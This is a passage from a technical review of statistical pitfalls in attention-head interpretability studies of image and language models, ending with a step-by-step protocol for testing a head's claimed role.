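Testing more heads also requires more random controls for each one. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, so no result could have passed. They used 250 random sets for their two strongest candidates, just enough for a result to pass. Testing all 144 heads this way would take at least 2,879 random controls per head.

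Picking the head with the largest measured effect also tends to overstate that effect. Suppose no head matters, and chance moves each measured change in accuracy by about 0.3 points. The best of 144 independent measurements will then typically show a gain of about 0.8 points. The largest gain that Lin and colleagues found among CLIP's 144 heads is subject to this bias. Correcting the p-value doesn't remove it. Researchers need to choose the head on one set of images and measure its effect on another, as *Head Pursuit* did with training and test questions.

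In large datasets, even tiny effects become statistically significant. In MambaVision-T, the real ablation and the null changed the log-probability of the correct class by significantly different amounts in almost every block. But the differences were small and barely affected how highly the model ranked the correct class, so they mostly reflected changes in confidence.

A result that isn't significant, like the one in the chest X-ray study, doesn't show that there is no effect. Kousar and Zia therefore decided before their main runs to count a difference within 0.10 points as negligible. The average difference between real and null damage in MambaVision-T had a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016, well inside that range. But an average over blocks can hide large effects in opposite directions, as it did in Swin-T, so a claim that one head has no effect needs an interval for that head.

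### Images, datasets and training seeds

The number of images a test needs depends on the head. When Li and colleagues removed a head from a supervised classifier, the effect on the output of that head's block varied more between images in later layers than in earlier ones. So a handful of images might be enough to describe an early head, but not a late one.

One way to check a selection of heads is to repeat it on two halves of the data. Kadir and Sonntag found that the two halves agreed on 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. But when they read the attention from different words in the prompt, typically only 49 of the heads stayed the same. Agreement between halves therefore shows that there were enough images, but it doesn't show that the method finds the right heads.

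A new dataset is a harder test of a measured effect. When Kousar and Zia altered the images, real and null damage differed in more blocks than on the unaltered images. With added noise, removing the content of the early Mamba blocks did up to 4.1 points more damage than the null. With blur or heavy compression, the null was usually more harmful where the two differed. A head's role can be stable even if its effect on accuracy varies. Removing CLIP's location heads helps on Waterbirds and hurts when the task is to name the country, as expected if those heads encode location.

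The largest remaining gap in the evidence concerns training seeds, which set a network's random starting weights. A literature search found no study that trains the same image classifier from several seeds and tests whether heads with the same effects reappear. Kousar and Zia couldn't test this because they had only one trained copy of each model size.

CLIP provides some indirect evidence. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* found sets of text heads in five separately trained encoders, and silencing them made typographic attacks less effective in each. This shows that a set of heads can have the same role in separately trained encoders, but not that each head in one encoder has a counterpart in another. The encoders also differ in size, so this isn't a controlled test of how the random seed affects heads.

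Language models allow more systematic tests because small ones are cheap to train. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained most of their 26 designs 50 times each. For each head $h$, they found the most similar head $h'$ in the same layer of every other copy and averaged the similarities:

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{h'}\,s(h,h'_n).$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two heads' attention patterns and $N$ is the number of copies. In a model with eight layers, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the end. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important. A score of 0.70 may overstate the agreement, because the best match among eight candidates will be fairly similar even by chance. The score also measures only where heads attend, not what information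 they supply.

Even when a kind of head recurs across training runs, its position can change. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous word in language models trained from different seeds. These heads appeared at about the same stage of training, between 512 and 2,000 steps, but in different places in the network.

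In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) looked for heads in video-generation models whose attention became concentrated on a few frames during training. In two runs of the same model, the selected heads shared five positions, all in the first block, where about 0.8 would be expected by chance across the whole network. But each run had selected eight of the 16 heads in that block, and two random choices of eight would share four on average. The block was therefore consistent across runs, but the particular heads within it were not. The heads also developed similar attention patterns in both runs, although the ablation experiments didn't establish any effect on video quality. For image classifiers, this only suggests that researchers should match heads across seeds by what they do rather than by their number.

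### A protocol for testing a claimed role

Suppose a researcher believes that a head supplies information about water to a bird classifier. A convincing test would take these steps:

1. State the prediction in advance. Removing the water from a picture should change the head's contribution, and replacing the bird should not. Decide how small an effect would count as negligible.
2. Split the images into one set for choosing the head and another for testing it. Keep a second dataset, with different birds and photographers, for the end.
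3. On the test images, patch in the head's output from a matched picture without water. Measure the change in the difference between the right and wrong classes' logits, and repeat with values between the two outputs. Add mean ablation as a check, with an average from suitable images.
4. Measure both the direct and the total effect. If they differ, find out which later components changed. If another head may supply the same information, remove the two separately and together.
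5. Compare the result with many random heads from the same or neighbouring layers, with random changes of the same size, and with heads that have a different label. Test other cues as well, such as colour or printed text, to see whether the effect is specific to water.
6. Report an interval for the effect and correct for every head tested, including those that didn't make it into the paper.
7. Repeat the test on the second dataset and on copies of the model trained from other seeds. In each copy, use one set of images to find the head whose effects match best, and another to test whether it behaves as predicted.
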